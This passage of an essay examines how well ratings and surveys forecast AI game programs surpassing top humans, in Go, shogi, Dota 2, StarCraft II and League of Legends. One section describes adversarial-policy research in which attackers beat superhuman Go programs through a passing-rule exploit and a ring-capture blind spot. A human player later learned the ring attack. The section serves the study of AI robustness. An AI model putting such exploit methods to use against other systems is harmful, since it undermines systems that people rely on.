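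|---|---|---|---|
| Zen on KGS, 2009–2013 | 5.5 in 2013 | 1.0 | 2016 |
| End of 1997 to 2013 | 5.5 in 2013 | 0.7 | 2018 |
| End of 1997 to 2015 | 6 in 2015 | 0.6 | 2020 |
| 2013 to 2015 | 6 in 2015 | 0.2 | 2031 |

A line through the stalled years before 2006 would never reach the level of top human players. The forecast in the last row is also very sensitive to Crazy Stone's strength in 2013. If the program was really 5 dan instead of 5½, the date moves from 2031 to about 2023, and if it was already 6 dan, the trend gives no date. People who extrapolated from the most recent results had the best information about current strength but the worst information about the rate of improvement.

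Yamashita's forecast also succeeded partly through luck. Programs had fallen about three grades behind his trend line by 2015, and AlphaGo then made up the difference within months.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. A policy network proposes promising moves, so the program can ignore most of the 250 possible moves, and a value network estimates who is winning. DeepMind trained the policy network on games between strong amateurs and improved it through self-play. It trained the value network on the results of self-play games.

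In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in London. It won all five formal games and three of five faster informal ones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives that version a rating of 3140. The later paper on AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, calls the 2015 version AlphaGo Fan and lists its rating as 3144.

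To compare AlphaGo's 3140 with Lee Sedol's rating, we need both on the same scale. The obvious source for Lee's rating is goratings.org, a website that rates professionals. When Rémi Coulom launched it in July 2015, Lee was seventh in the world with 2590. Before the match he was fifth with 3515. The site had moved its zero point in between, so the 925-point difference does not measure how much he improved. Anyone who compared AlphaGo's rating with the July list would have given the program a 96% chance of winning each game.

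The later list is the right one, because DeepMind had tied AlphaGo's scale to Fan Hui's rating of about 2900 on that list. AlphaGo's rating of 3140 is 224 points above the 2916 that a forecaster quoted for Fan, which implies an expected score of 78% against him. AlphaGo had scored 8 out of 10 against him, counting the informal games. The agreement is unsurprising, because Fan's games with AlphaGo helped to set its place on the human scale. A rating gap estimated from ten games at that score has a standard error of about 140 points.

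Lee was 375 points ahead of the October version. AlphaGo's chance of winning a game was therefore

1 / (1 + 10^(375/400)) ≈ 0.10.

The calculation can ignore draws, because White's 7½ points of compensation for moving second rule them out in ordinary play. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game was p = 0.10, its chance of winning at least three games out of five was 10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵, or just under 1%. If its true rating was one standard error higher, the chance was still only about 6%.

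The version that played in March was a different program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, rates the March version at 3739.

| Version | Rating | Lead over Lee (3515) | Chance of winning a game | Expected wins in five games | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 3140 | −375 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9% |
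| March 2016 | 3739 | +224 | 78% | 3.9 | 93% |

AlphaGo won four games, almost exactly what the second row predicts. But DeepMind included the match result when it calculated the rating of 3739, so the prediction mostly reflects the result itself. A 4–1 score over five games corresponds to a lead of 241 points, with a standard error of nearly 200, and would put the program at 3756, only 17 points above DeepMind's figure. DeepMind had a good reason to include the match. Its researchers explain that without games against people, self-play would have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high.

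The formula printed in the 2017 paper uses powers of *e* where the usual one uses powers of 10, so anyone who recalculates these odds with it will get only 62% for a 200-point lead. The caption beside the ratings gives 75%, which fits the usual formula.

Before the match, the public could calculate only the first row. More than 500 people entered forecasts in Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016). One commenter calculated AlphaGo's 10% chance from the published ratings, treated it as the chance of winning the match, and added five percentage points in case the program had improved. The crowd's forecast was 55% at the time. It ended at 98%, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo was two games ahead, so the 55% is a better measure of the crowd's foresight.

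The commenter's arithmetic was nearly right for the October version of AlphaGo, but the commenter wrongly treated improvement since then as a small correction. AlphaGo gained about 595 rating points in five months, by DeepMind's later figures, and people outside the company had no rating list that tracked this gain.

The day before the first game, Brundage tried to estimate the improvement. DeepMind had tested how AlphaGo's rating rose with more hardware at two seconds a move. Brundage extended that relation to about five minutes a move, 150 times as long, and reached a rating of around 3500. This implies a gain of roughly 50 points per doubling and a nearly even match. The estimate may count some thinking time twice, since AlphaGo already had more than two seconds a move against Fan Hui. But Brundage also expected improvements to the program beyond this, and he gave AlphaGo "a very good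 chance".

### When programs passed the best humans

A 4–1 win is weak evidence about ratings. A player facing an equal opponent wins at least four games out of five 19% of the time, and Lee was not the top-rated player in 2016. The evidence became much stronger in January 2017, when a new version called AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against leading professionals without a loss. If the games were independent, a program with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 60. Master was therefore at least about 515 points stronger than its opponents under those conditions.

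Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May of that year. She also relies partly on AlphaGo Zero's later record of 89 wins in 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the Elo formula would rate AlphaGo Zero at least as highly as him. She estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and took another thirty years to pass the best players.

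Go programs reached the match milestone in March 2016 and the rating milestone sometime between October 2015 and January 2017. Yamashita's forecast of 2015 was close by either measure, while Coulom's estimate of ten years was about eight years too long.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance abruptly, cited AlphaGo and its successors as examples. In his view, programs were a decade or more from beating top professionals until a new method closed the gap almost at once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects more gradual progress, has argued that little money had gone into computer Go before DeepMind arrived, so people should have expected a jump once a large laboratory took the problem seriously. Before the Lee match, Brundage had similarly argued that AlphaGo should be compared with a trend adjusted for hardware, staff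 and data.

The size of the jump depends first on the unit of measurement. At the 2017 summit where AlphaGo played Ke Jie, Okun reported handicaps that DeepMind had measured between versions. The next table combines these handicaps with the published ratings. It uses a rating of about 1900 for Crazy Stone, from a chart in DeepMind (2017).

| Stronger program | Weaker program | Stones given | Rating gap | Points per stone |
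|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Crazy Stone | 4 | about 1,240 | 310 |
| AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Fan | 3 | 595 | 198 |
| AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Lee | 3 | 1,119 | 373 |

Measured in handicap stones, the October program was four years ahead of Zen's old pace of one dan a year, and the March program was seven years ahead. David Silver, who led the research, warned that these handicaps may not carry over to games with humans. AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, so a version that receives three stones may waste part of the advantage. Results against professionals suggest a smaller lead of about four stones, or four years, since Crazy Stone could beat a 9-dan with four stones and AlphaGo beat one with none.

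A break of four to seven years is still large, and it is much better supported than one of a decade or more. One way to get the longer figure is to measure against the pace of 2013 to 2015, the flattest part of the record, at which four stones would take about twenty years. Another is to convert the whole rating gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Lee, some 1,840 points, at the European federation's 100 points per dan. That gives 18 years, but the rate is too low, because the handicaps in the table show that a stone was worth two to four times as much between these programs.

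Silver, Huang and colleagues rated AlphaGo with different amounts of hardware, which allows a direct test of whether its strength departed from what would be expected from the extra resources. The last column compares each version with Crazy Stone's rating of 1900.

| Processors | GPUs | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 | 280 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 | 840 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 | 950 |
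| 48 | 8 | 2890 | 990 |
| 428 | 64 | 2937 | 1,040 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 | 1,180 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | 1,240 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | 1,270 |

Brundage emphasised the first row. Crazy Stone ran on slightly fewer than 48 processors and no GPU. On similar hardware, AlphaGo was only a little stronger than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Increasing the hardware to the largest cluster was alone enough to raise the same program from amateur to professional level.

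The second row weakens this argument. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, many times what a doubling of computing power usually adds. The most likely explanation is that the single GPU was a bottleneck, because all 40 parallel search threads needed it to evaluate positions. If so, the one-GPU version is a poor baseline for judging the method. On a single machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo already had four fifths of its eventual lead. Using 176 GPUs, as in the Fan Hui match, added only 250 points. Commenters in the Go forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* had noticed how quickly the gains levelled off, and one pointed out that 280 GPUs were barely better than 112.

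Most of AlphaGo's jump over earlier programs came from its neural networks. Crazy Stone could not have made the same gain with more hardware. Even at a generous 100 rating points per doubling of computing power, gaining 990 points would take about a thousand times as much computing power, and the returns were already diminishing.

The table counts only the hardware used during play, however, so it leaves out the resources needed to develop the networks. DeepMind trained them for weeks on 50 GPUs, using a large collection of games from KGS. It also had 15 to 20 people on the project, when most Go programs were written by one or two people or a small university group. AlphaGo Zero needed much less hardware to play, but its training still took a lot of computing. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. It played on a single machine with four of Google's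 TPUs (chips built for neural networks), while the earlier version had used 48. But in those three days it had played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, that is over 12 years of searching, so some 1,500 searches must have run at once.

Neural networks also improved Go programs built without DeepMind's resources. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two people, gained two to three dan within months and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan. A jump was therefore under way across the whole field, and DeepMind's money and staff made it happen sooner and made it larger. Nobody could have derived the size of the jump from the trend in ratings and hardware alone.

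Brundage and Christiano are right that a forecast should have allowed for a large company entering a small field. Champandard's colleagues did so in 2015, though they gave no number. Later results give more support to Yudkowsky's reading. Better network designs added about 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5185, almost 1,450 points above the program that had beaten Lee nineteen months before AlphaGo Zero was published. Even without looking ahead, its neural network had a rating of 3055, close to AlphaGo Fan's rating on 176 GPUs.

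These later ratings are a better measure of how the programs perform against one another than of how they compare with people. The 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. That result doesn't show how well the ratings would predict games against an opponent who plays in an entirely different way.

### Amateurs beat the superhuman programs

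KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, later became the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This let it look for positions that KataGo misjudged instead of learning to play Go well.

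The first attack exploited the rules for ending a game. KataGo, playing without any search, passed when it seemed to have won, and the attacker passed too. The scoring rules then gave the attacker the win because a few of its stones were still in KataGo's territory. The attack won 99.9% of games and took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while it could still affect the result, and trained a new attacker.

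The second attack is more serious because it wins through play on the board. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. With 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the protected KataGo lost 1,007 of 1,052 games. Even when it searched ten million steps per move, the attacker still won 72% of the time. Training for this attack took less than 14% as much as KataGo's own training.

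The attacker is a terrible Go player that an ordinary amateur can beat. But it won 1,007 games and lost 45 against a program that beats every professional, which by the Elo formula puts it 540 points above that program. The amateur should then be rated higher still, even though the program would beat the amateur. A single rating per player cannot represent this kind of cycle, and this one includes a player at the very top of the scale. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that such cycles become rarer in real games as players get stronger.

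People can use the second attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in early 2023, although he was several stones weaker than the professionals KataGo could beat. The attack also beat other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained against, so the weakness probably comes from something these programs share rather than a bug in KataGo. Chess grandmasters also prepared anti-computer strategies for matches, but these mostly helped players who were already near the machine's level to draw.

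KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training attacker and defender against each other, and using a different type of neural network, the transformer. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same ring.

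This does not change when programs passed the best humans. A professional who plays normal Go against KataGo will still lose, and KataGo's rating predicts that result well because it comes from games against opponents who also play normal Go. The point at which no human can beat the best program is a later milestone, and the rating contains almost no information about it. The rating formula implied that amateurs had almost no chance against KataGo years before Pelrine, an amateur, beat it.

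## Shogi programs against Japanese professionals

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has a rule that kept programs weak for a long time. A captured piece changes sides, and its new owner can later use a turn to drop it on almost any empty square. Players choose from about 80 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess. The board also never empties, so games tend to get more complicated toward the end.

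*ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, a set of slides from around 2008 by Kunihito Hoki, a chemist who had written the shogi program Bonanza, put the number of possible games at 10^120 for chess, 10^220 for shogi and 10^360 for Go. Hoki rated the best shogi programs a little above amateur 5-dan and the best Go programs at amateur 1-kyu, so programs looked likely to beat top shogi players well before top Go players. Yet the reigning Meijin, the holder of shogi's oldest title, lost to a program in 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Much of the delay came from the difficulty of getting the best shogi players to play against programs.

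### The survey of 1996

The 1996 shogi yearbook asked professionals when a computer would beat a professional. In some of the best-known answers, Kunio Yonenaga, Hifumi Katō, Satoshi Murayama and Keiichi Sanada said it would never happen. Masataka Gōda thought it would happen but gave no year. Toshiyuki Moriuchi said 2010, and Yoshiharu Habu, who held all seven major titles in 1996, said 2015.

A program first beat an active professional in a serious game without a handicap in 2013, so Moriuchi's forecast was three years early and Habu's was two years late. People often retell Habu's answer as a forecast of his own defeat, but he never played such a match. If we count the Meijin's defeat instead, Habu was two years early. Either way, his forecast from 19 years ahead was better than most of those that computer scientists and chess players made from eight years ahead in the 1989 chess survey.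 Neither Moriuchi nor Habu based his year on ratings, and with only two dated answers we can't rule out luck.

Researchers were more cautious about dates. In *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004*, Takizawa, who had written the first shogi program in 1974, rated the best programs at about amateur 5-dan and expected a program to beat a professional "in the near future". Because Takizawa gave no year, the forecast can't be scored.

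The results available at the time would have given an unreliable forecast anyway. From 2003 to 2005, programs won an exhibition game each year against the professional Katsumata, who gave up a rook and a bishop in the first game, a rook in the second and a bishop in the third. Extending that series would have predicted a win on equal terms by about 2007, but the games lasted less than an hour, and the programs' three wins show only that the handicaps were large enough.

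In October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association banned professionals from playing computers without its permission. Without such games, nobody could rate programs relative to professionals, according to a remark quoted in the forum thread *Recent computer progress in Shogi*.

### The matches, 2007 to 2017

In March 2007, the association made an exception for Bonanza, the previous year's computer champion, to play Akira Watanabe, who held the Ryūō title. Bonanza searched every legal move, an approach borrowed from chess, and learned how to judge positions from records of human games. It lost after missing a threat near the end, but it played much better than people had expected. In 2008, Watanabe said he expected to beat programs for another ten years.

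The Information Processing Society of Japan formally challenged the professionals in April 2010. That October its system Akara, in which four programs voted on each move, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, a leading women's professional. The win was weak evidence about how programs would do against the top men, because Shimizu had scored 18% in 163 recorded games against male professionals, which corresponds to a deficit of about 260 rating points.

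Most of the later games belonged to a series called Denōsen. The results below, except Akara's, come from Takizawa's (2020) history of the computer championship, *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史（６）*. None of the games had a handicap.

| Year | Human side | Programs' wins | Human wins | Draws | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Akira Watanabe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
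| 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2013 | five professionals | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2014 | five professionals | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2015 | five professionals | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2017 | Amahiko Satō, reigning Meijin | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Yonenaga, who had answered "never" in 1996, became the first former Meijin to lose to a program. Hoki had told him that an odd king move at the start would confuse programs descended from Bonanza. Yonenaga tried it, and it seemed to work for a while before his position collapsed.

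In 2013 the program GPS Shogi beat Hiroyuki Miura, who was in the top class of the professional league. Its developers borrowed 666 iMacs from a student computer room at the University of Tokyo and added 13 other machines, which together examined about 250 million positions a second (Kaneko and Tanaka, 2013, *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩*). One machine kept a tree of likely continuations and gave each of the others a branch to search. The network looked about four plies further ahead than a single computer could. Each extra ply therefore took about five times as much computing (5.1⁴ is about 676), even though a typical position has 80 legal moves.

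The organisers then limited each program to one six-core processor for the 2014 match. Programmers could not change anything after a preliminary tournament in November, while the professionals practised against the programs they would face. The programs still won 4–1.

The professionals' win in 2015 owed a lot to this kind of practice. Chikara Akutsu lured one of the program AWAKE's pieces into a known trap, and its programmer resigned after 21 moves. In another game, Takuya Nagase chose not to promote a bishop, which is legal but almost never useful. The program Selene was not written to handle such a move, so it failed to respond to the check and forfeited.

 

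### The society declares the contest over

In October 2015 the society ended its project without having played a top professional. In *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言*, Matsubara (2015), who chaired the project, announced that an analysis had found that programs had caught up with the top professionals as of February 2015. He defined catching up as being likely to win more than half of a large number of games, and a top professional as someone who had held several titles, such as Meijin or Ryūō, over a number of years. He acknowledged that no such player had faced a program since Watanabe in 2007, but said that the project had in effect reached its goal.

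The declaration contains no ratings or margin of error. For the analysis, it cites a two-page article that Yoshiyuki Kotani published in August 2014. That article can't have measured anything in February 2015, so the date was either a projection or came from another source.

The games alone were not enough to support the claim. Between 2013 and 2015, programs scored 9½ out of 15 against active professionals, which corresponds to a lead of 95 rating points with a standard error of about 90. The 15 opponents did not include Habu, whose rating in 2014 was more than 100 points above anyone else's. The second-rated player, Masayuki Toyoshima, was the only professional to win in the 2014 series. However, the programs ran on restricted hardware in 2014 and 2015, so those games understated their strength.

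### Joining the two scales

A better comparison needs the professionals and the programs on one scale. Hiroshi Yamashita, whose forecast for Go was close, also wrote the shogi program YSS. Yamashita (2014), *将棋名人のレーティングと棋譜分析*, shows how to build such a scale from the quality of moves.

He had Bonanza check every move from the fortieth onwards, leaving out positions that were already lopsided, and calculated how much a player's mistakes cost per move. To turn this into a rating, he used 1,613 games from Shogi Club 24, an online server where the players' ratings were known. The average cost fell steadily as ratings rose, and a straight line through the results gave

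rating = 4620 − 3148 × average cost per move,

where a pawn is worth 0.87. A player who reduces the average cost by 0.1 therefore gains 315 points.

Habu's play in 536 title-match games was rated at 3246, and a second program, GPSFish, rated it at 3347. The best program Yamashita examined, NineDayFever, had a rating of 3316 on floodgate, a server where programs play one another. By this measure, Habu and NineDayFever were about level in mid-2014.

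A single program, YSS, linked the two servers' ratings. In 2007 floodgate's operators set its scale so that YSS had the same rating there as on Shogi Club 24. Yamashita's formula, however, came from games played in 2003 and 2004. The top human rating on Shogi Club 24 rose from 3003 in 2004 to 3312 in 2012. If that rise was all inflation, three years of it, from 2004 to 2007, would make the programs look about 115 points too strong.

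Habu's figure also extrapolates more than 500 points beyond the data, because the strongest group of players Yamashita used to fit the formula was rated around 2700, with only 22 games. The method plainly fails for programs. It rated NineDayFever's moves at about 3800, almost 500 points above the program's floodgate rating, probably because programs tend to agree with one another about which moves are good. Yamashita pointed out that Bonanza would find no mistakes in its own games.

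Another comparison, based on his paper, is less favorable to the programs. He calculated professionals' ratings from their results against one another, then found that adding 1,399 points to Katō's ratings made them match the quality of Katō's moves. Adding the same amount to Habu's rating of 2060 gives 3459, which is 143 points above NineDayFever's rating. With that gap, the program would have scored about 30% against Habu.

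The estimated gap in mid-2014 varies by more than 200 points depending on how we join the scales. The estimated date when programs passed Habu varies much less, because they were improving so fast. The best programs on floodgate gained 368 points between 2013 and 2015, or about 184 a year. At that rate, they would have passed Habu in early 2014 using the lowest of the three estimates of the gap, and in spring 2015 using the highest. Correcting for the possible inflation adds seven or eight months. Gains against other programs may not carry over fully to games against people, which would spread the dates further, but February 2015 is a reasonable estimate. In chess, where machines gained perhaps 40 points a year, the same uncertainty about the scales would have moved the date by five years.

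### What the 2017 match could show

Ponanza beat Satō on 1 April and 20 May 2017, under conditions that were fair to Satō. The professional Kazuki Kimura explained in *講演「人工知能について思うこと」* that the organisers gave each player five hours because three was a little short for a human and six would be tiring.

Two games are still very few. If Ponanza had been exactly as strong as Satō, it would have had a 25% chance of winning both. It had also won two games against Yamasaki the year before, but the chance of winning four straight games against equal opponents is still about 6%.

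The match is even weaker evidence about 2015, because programs had had two more years to improve. If they were level with Satō in February 2015 and kept gaining 184 points a year, they were about 400 points ahead by the match and had an 83% chance of winning both games. If they were 200 points behind him in 2015 and improved at the same rate, they were about 200 ahead by 2017 and still had a 58% chance. The 2–0 result fits the society's claim, but it fits almost as well with the society having made that claim a year too early.

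Satō also did not clearly meet the society's definition of a top professional, since he had first become Meijin only the year before. *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, a study of professional openings, however, treats the 2013 series as the point when programs broadly passed human strength. That is plausible for professionals in general, but the 2013 games provide little evidence about whether programs had passed Habu.

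The society was right in principle to rely on ratings. Its standard was winning more than half of many games, and showing that a program scores 55% rather than 50% takes about 400 games, far more than any champion would agree to play. A match would also have needed the association's permission and a sponsor's money. The announcement was weak because it gave a month but none of the figures readers needed to check it. With the ratings available at the time, the society could have said that programs had probably caught up with Habu sometime between early 2014 and late 2015.

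## Ratings of AI players in Dota 2, StarCraft II and League of Legends

Shogi programs gained about 184 rating points a year as they passed the professionals, so there was time to organise matches and debate the results. In some video games, a single training run has taken a program through the whole range of human skill in months. The laboratory can rate every version it saves during training, but outsiders usually see those ratings only afterwards, if at all.

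### OpenAI Five's internal rating

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI began training OpenAI Five on 30 June 2018. The system controlled each of its team's five characters, called heroes, with a copy of the same neural network. It learned by playing against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest.

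*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team rated OpenAI Five. They compared it with a pool of reference agents that had fixed ratings in TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating players in team games. An agent that acts at random has a rating of 0. A lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games and is equivalent to a lead of 241 Elo points. Because the reference agents were all programs, only games against people could show where humans belonged on the scale.

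The team plotted these ratings against training compute, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. The rating rose rapidly to 200 early in training. That gain equals 24 steps, each large enough to win 80% of games against the previous level, or about 5,800 Elo points in total. Berner and colleagues suspect the rise was so fast because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently. Anyone extending this early rise in a straight line would have predicted a win over the world champions far too soon.

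### Two losses and two wins

OpenAI Five lost two exhibition games in August 2018 at The International, Dota 2's world championship, the first to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and the second to a team of Chinese veterans. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport.

These four games are weak evidence that OpenAI Five improved. If it had been exactly as strong as its opponents on both occasions, it would still have had a 6% chance of losing the first two games and winning the last two. The internal ratings are much better evidence because they rest on far more games, but they measure only how much the program improved, not how far it was from the champions.

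### Would the curve have dated the win?

To predict when OpenAI Five would beat the world champions, someone at OpenAI would have had to know the champions' rating on the internal scale. The two losses provided little evidence of it. A program with a 75% chance of winning each game loses two in a row 6% of the time, so OpenAI Five might already have been the stronger side or might have been far behind. OpenAI also tested it against other professional teams during training, which would have narrowed the range of plausible ratings for the champions. The published curve marks the rating at which the program began to beat each kind of opponent, up to the world champions, but nobody could have placed the champions' mark before the match.

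It is also hard to convert compute into dates. The program had used roughly 600 petaflop/s-days by mid-December 2018, and 770 by the match against OG. If a forecaster in December had known that 770 would be enough, the average rate since June, about 3.5 a day, would have pointed to early February. Training didn't reach that total until April because the rate fell by more than half.

The compute needed to reach a given level of skill also differed between OpenAI's two training runs. The game and the program's design changed many times during the first run, while the second, called Rerun, used the final design from the start. After two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the first run's compute, Rerun was beating the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, a lead of more than 670 Elo points. A forecaster who relied on the first run's curve of skill against compute would have overestimated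 the compute Rerun needed by at least a factor of five.

With the rating curve, OpenAI's staff could reasonably have expected to beat the champions within months instead of years, but they couldn't have predicted the month. Outsiders didn't have the curve, though they could have looked at AlphaGo, which gained about 595 points in the five months before it played Lee Sedol. That precedent suggested the gap in Dota 2 might close within a year if OpenAI kept training, and it closed in less than eight months. A forecaster who assumed the 40 points a year typical of chess would have expected even a 100-point gap to take two and a half years to close. An outsider's forecast depended more on whether OpenAI would keep training than on any estimate of the program's current strength.

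### A game that keeps changing

The rules of chess stay the same from year to year, so an old program can play a new one under identical conditions. But Dota 2's developer, Valve, regularly releases patches that change the heroes, items and map. OpenAI modified its Dota 2 network more than twenty times during the training run so that training could continue after changes to the game or the network's design.

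Both public tests came soon after such changes. The team moved to version 7.19 on 17 August 2018, days before the losses at The International. A day later it adopted the normal rule that a team shares one courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes. In April 2019, it switched to version 7.21d eight days before the match with OG. A rating earned before a patch may overstate how well the program plays after it, though human opponents also have to adapt.

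Patches also distort the published curve. To put every version of the program on one scale, the researchers rated them all in the final version of the game. This makes the early versions look weaker than they were, because they had trained under earlier rules. The curve bends at around 600 petaflop/s-days, close to when a major patch came out and the program gained the ability to pay to revive a dead hero. Berner and colleagues think the mismatch in rules contributed to the bend. Because the ratings were recalculated in the final version of the game, a trend line fitted to the published curve uses ratings that were not available in 2018.

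### The restricted rules and the public games

OpenAI Five also played a reduced form of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player temporarily control several units. There are about 4.9 million ways to fill two opposing teams from 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion from 117. The program followed fixed scripts for which items to buy and the order in which its heroes learned abilities.

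The program received game data directly instead of looking at a screen, and it took in everything its team could see at once, while a human has to move around the map and click for details. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with a typical 250 for people responding to a visual cue. Berner and colleagues doubt that these differences biased the comparison much. The smaller hero pool is a more serious concern because it removed most of the strategies that professionals had spent years learning. The program met the milestone of beating the champions, OG, at restricted Dota 2, but nobody can calculate from its internal rating how much later it would have beaten them at the full game.

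After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program from 18 to 21 April. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. OpenAI counted a game as a win when the humans abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Without those games, the program's win rate is 99.0%. If we treat the public as one average opponent, that small drop lowers the program's lead from about 890 Elo points to about 800.

Neither figure is much help in predicting how OpenAI Five would do against champions, who might also beat the average public team nearly every time. The games were a better test of whether people could find its weaknesses. Twenty-nine teams won the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, so at least 13 of these were repeat wins. Either a few very strong teams took part, or some teams had found tactics that worked. The public had only four days to look for weaknesses, and OG had only two games, without the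 kind of practice that helped the shogi professionals win in 2015.

### AlphaStar's matches

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players build bases and armies, each playing as one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). Its online service gives each player a matchmaking rating (MMR), which works much like Elo, and uses it to find opponents of similar strength. An AI that plays on this service gets a rating in the same pool as human players, which OpenAI Five's internal system could not provide.

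DeepMind presented its StarCraft program AlphaStar on 24 January 2019 and showed games from the previous month in which AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, although Wünsch normally played Zerg. The humans faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they had little chance to learn one opponent's habits.

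The results started a dispute about what AlphaStar could see and how fast it could act. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while a human sees only what the camera shows. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure, because AlphaStar had exceeded 1,000 actions a minute during important battles, with a precision no human could match.

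DeepMind had meanwhile trained a version that had to move the camera. Its rating on DeepMind's internal scale exceeded 7,000 MMR, nearly as high as that of the version without this restriction. Komincz beat it in a live game on the day of the presentation by repeatedly attacking its base with a small force, which kept drawing its army back. One loss isn't enough to show that the rating was wrong, but this was the only one of the eleven games in which AlphaStar had to move the camera.

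### What 99.8% means

Later that year DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the European ladder under stricter limits. It saw the map through a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five-second period, conditions that Wünsch had approved. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report the results in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. A version trained only to imitate human games averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of further training, AlphaStar reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region.

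AlphaStar's best ladder rating was more than 700 points below its internal rating from January. The comparison is rough because the action limits and game versions differed, but it fits DeepMind's experience with AlphaGo, whose ratings were inflated when based on self-play alone. Berner and colleagues write that AlphaStar trained in a league where some agents learned specifically to beat certain others. A high rating in such a league partly reflects skill against opponents unlike any human, which is another reason for caution.

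A player who is better than 99.8% of others is also still much weaker than the champion. On a ladder with 100,000 players, up to 200 people would rank higher. If players' strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 Elo points, a player at the 99.8% mark is 2.9 standard deviations above the average and the best player is about 4.3 above it, a gap of roughly 415 points. The lower-rated player would win about 8% of games against the champion and have a 0.5% chance of winning a best-of-five match.

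Percentiles also depend on how many weak players take part. If another 100,000 beginners joined this ladder, a player ranked 200th would move from above 99.8% to above 99.9% without improving. To predict a win over the champion, a forecaster needs the champion's rating, which a percentile doesn't provide.

Players who had agreed to take part could meet AlphaStar on the ladder without being told, so they had almost no chance to prepare, and its rating mostly measures how it did against their ordinary strategies. AlphaStar met the Grandmaster milestone in 2019, but DeepMind did not follow the ladder test with a formal match against the world champion, so it is unknown when such a program could have won one.

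### Grok 5's challenge to T1

On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a test that would have settled the camera and speed questions in advance. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that he wanted Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, to play "the best human team" at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends, from Riot Games, is a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2. OpenAI Five had trained for months on one game, but Musk described Grok 5 as able to play any game after reading its instructions.

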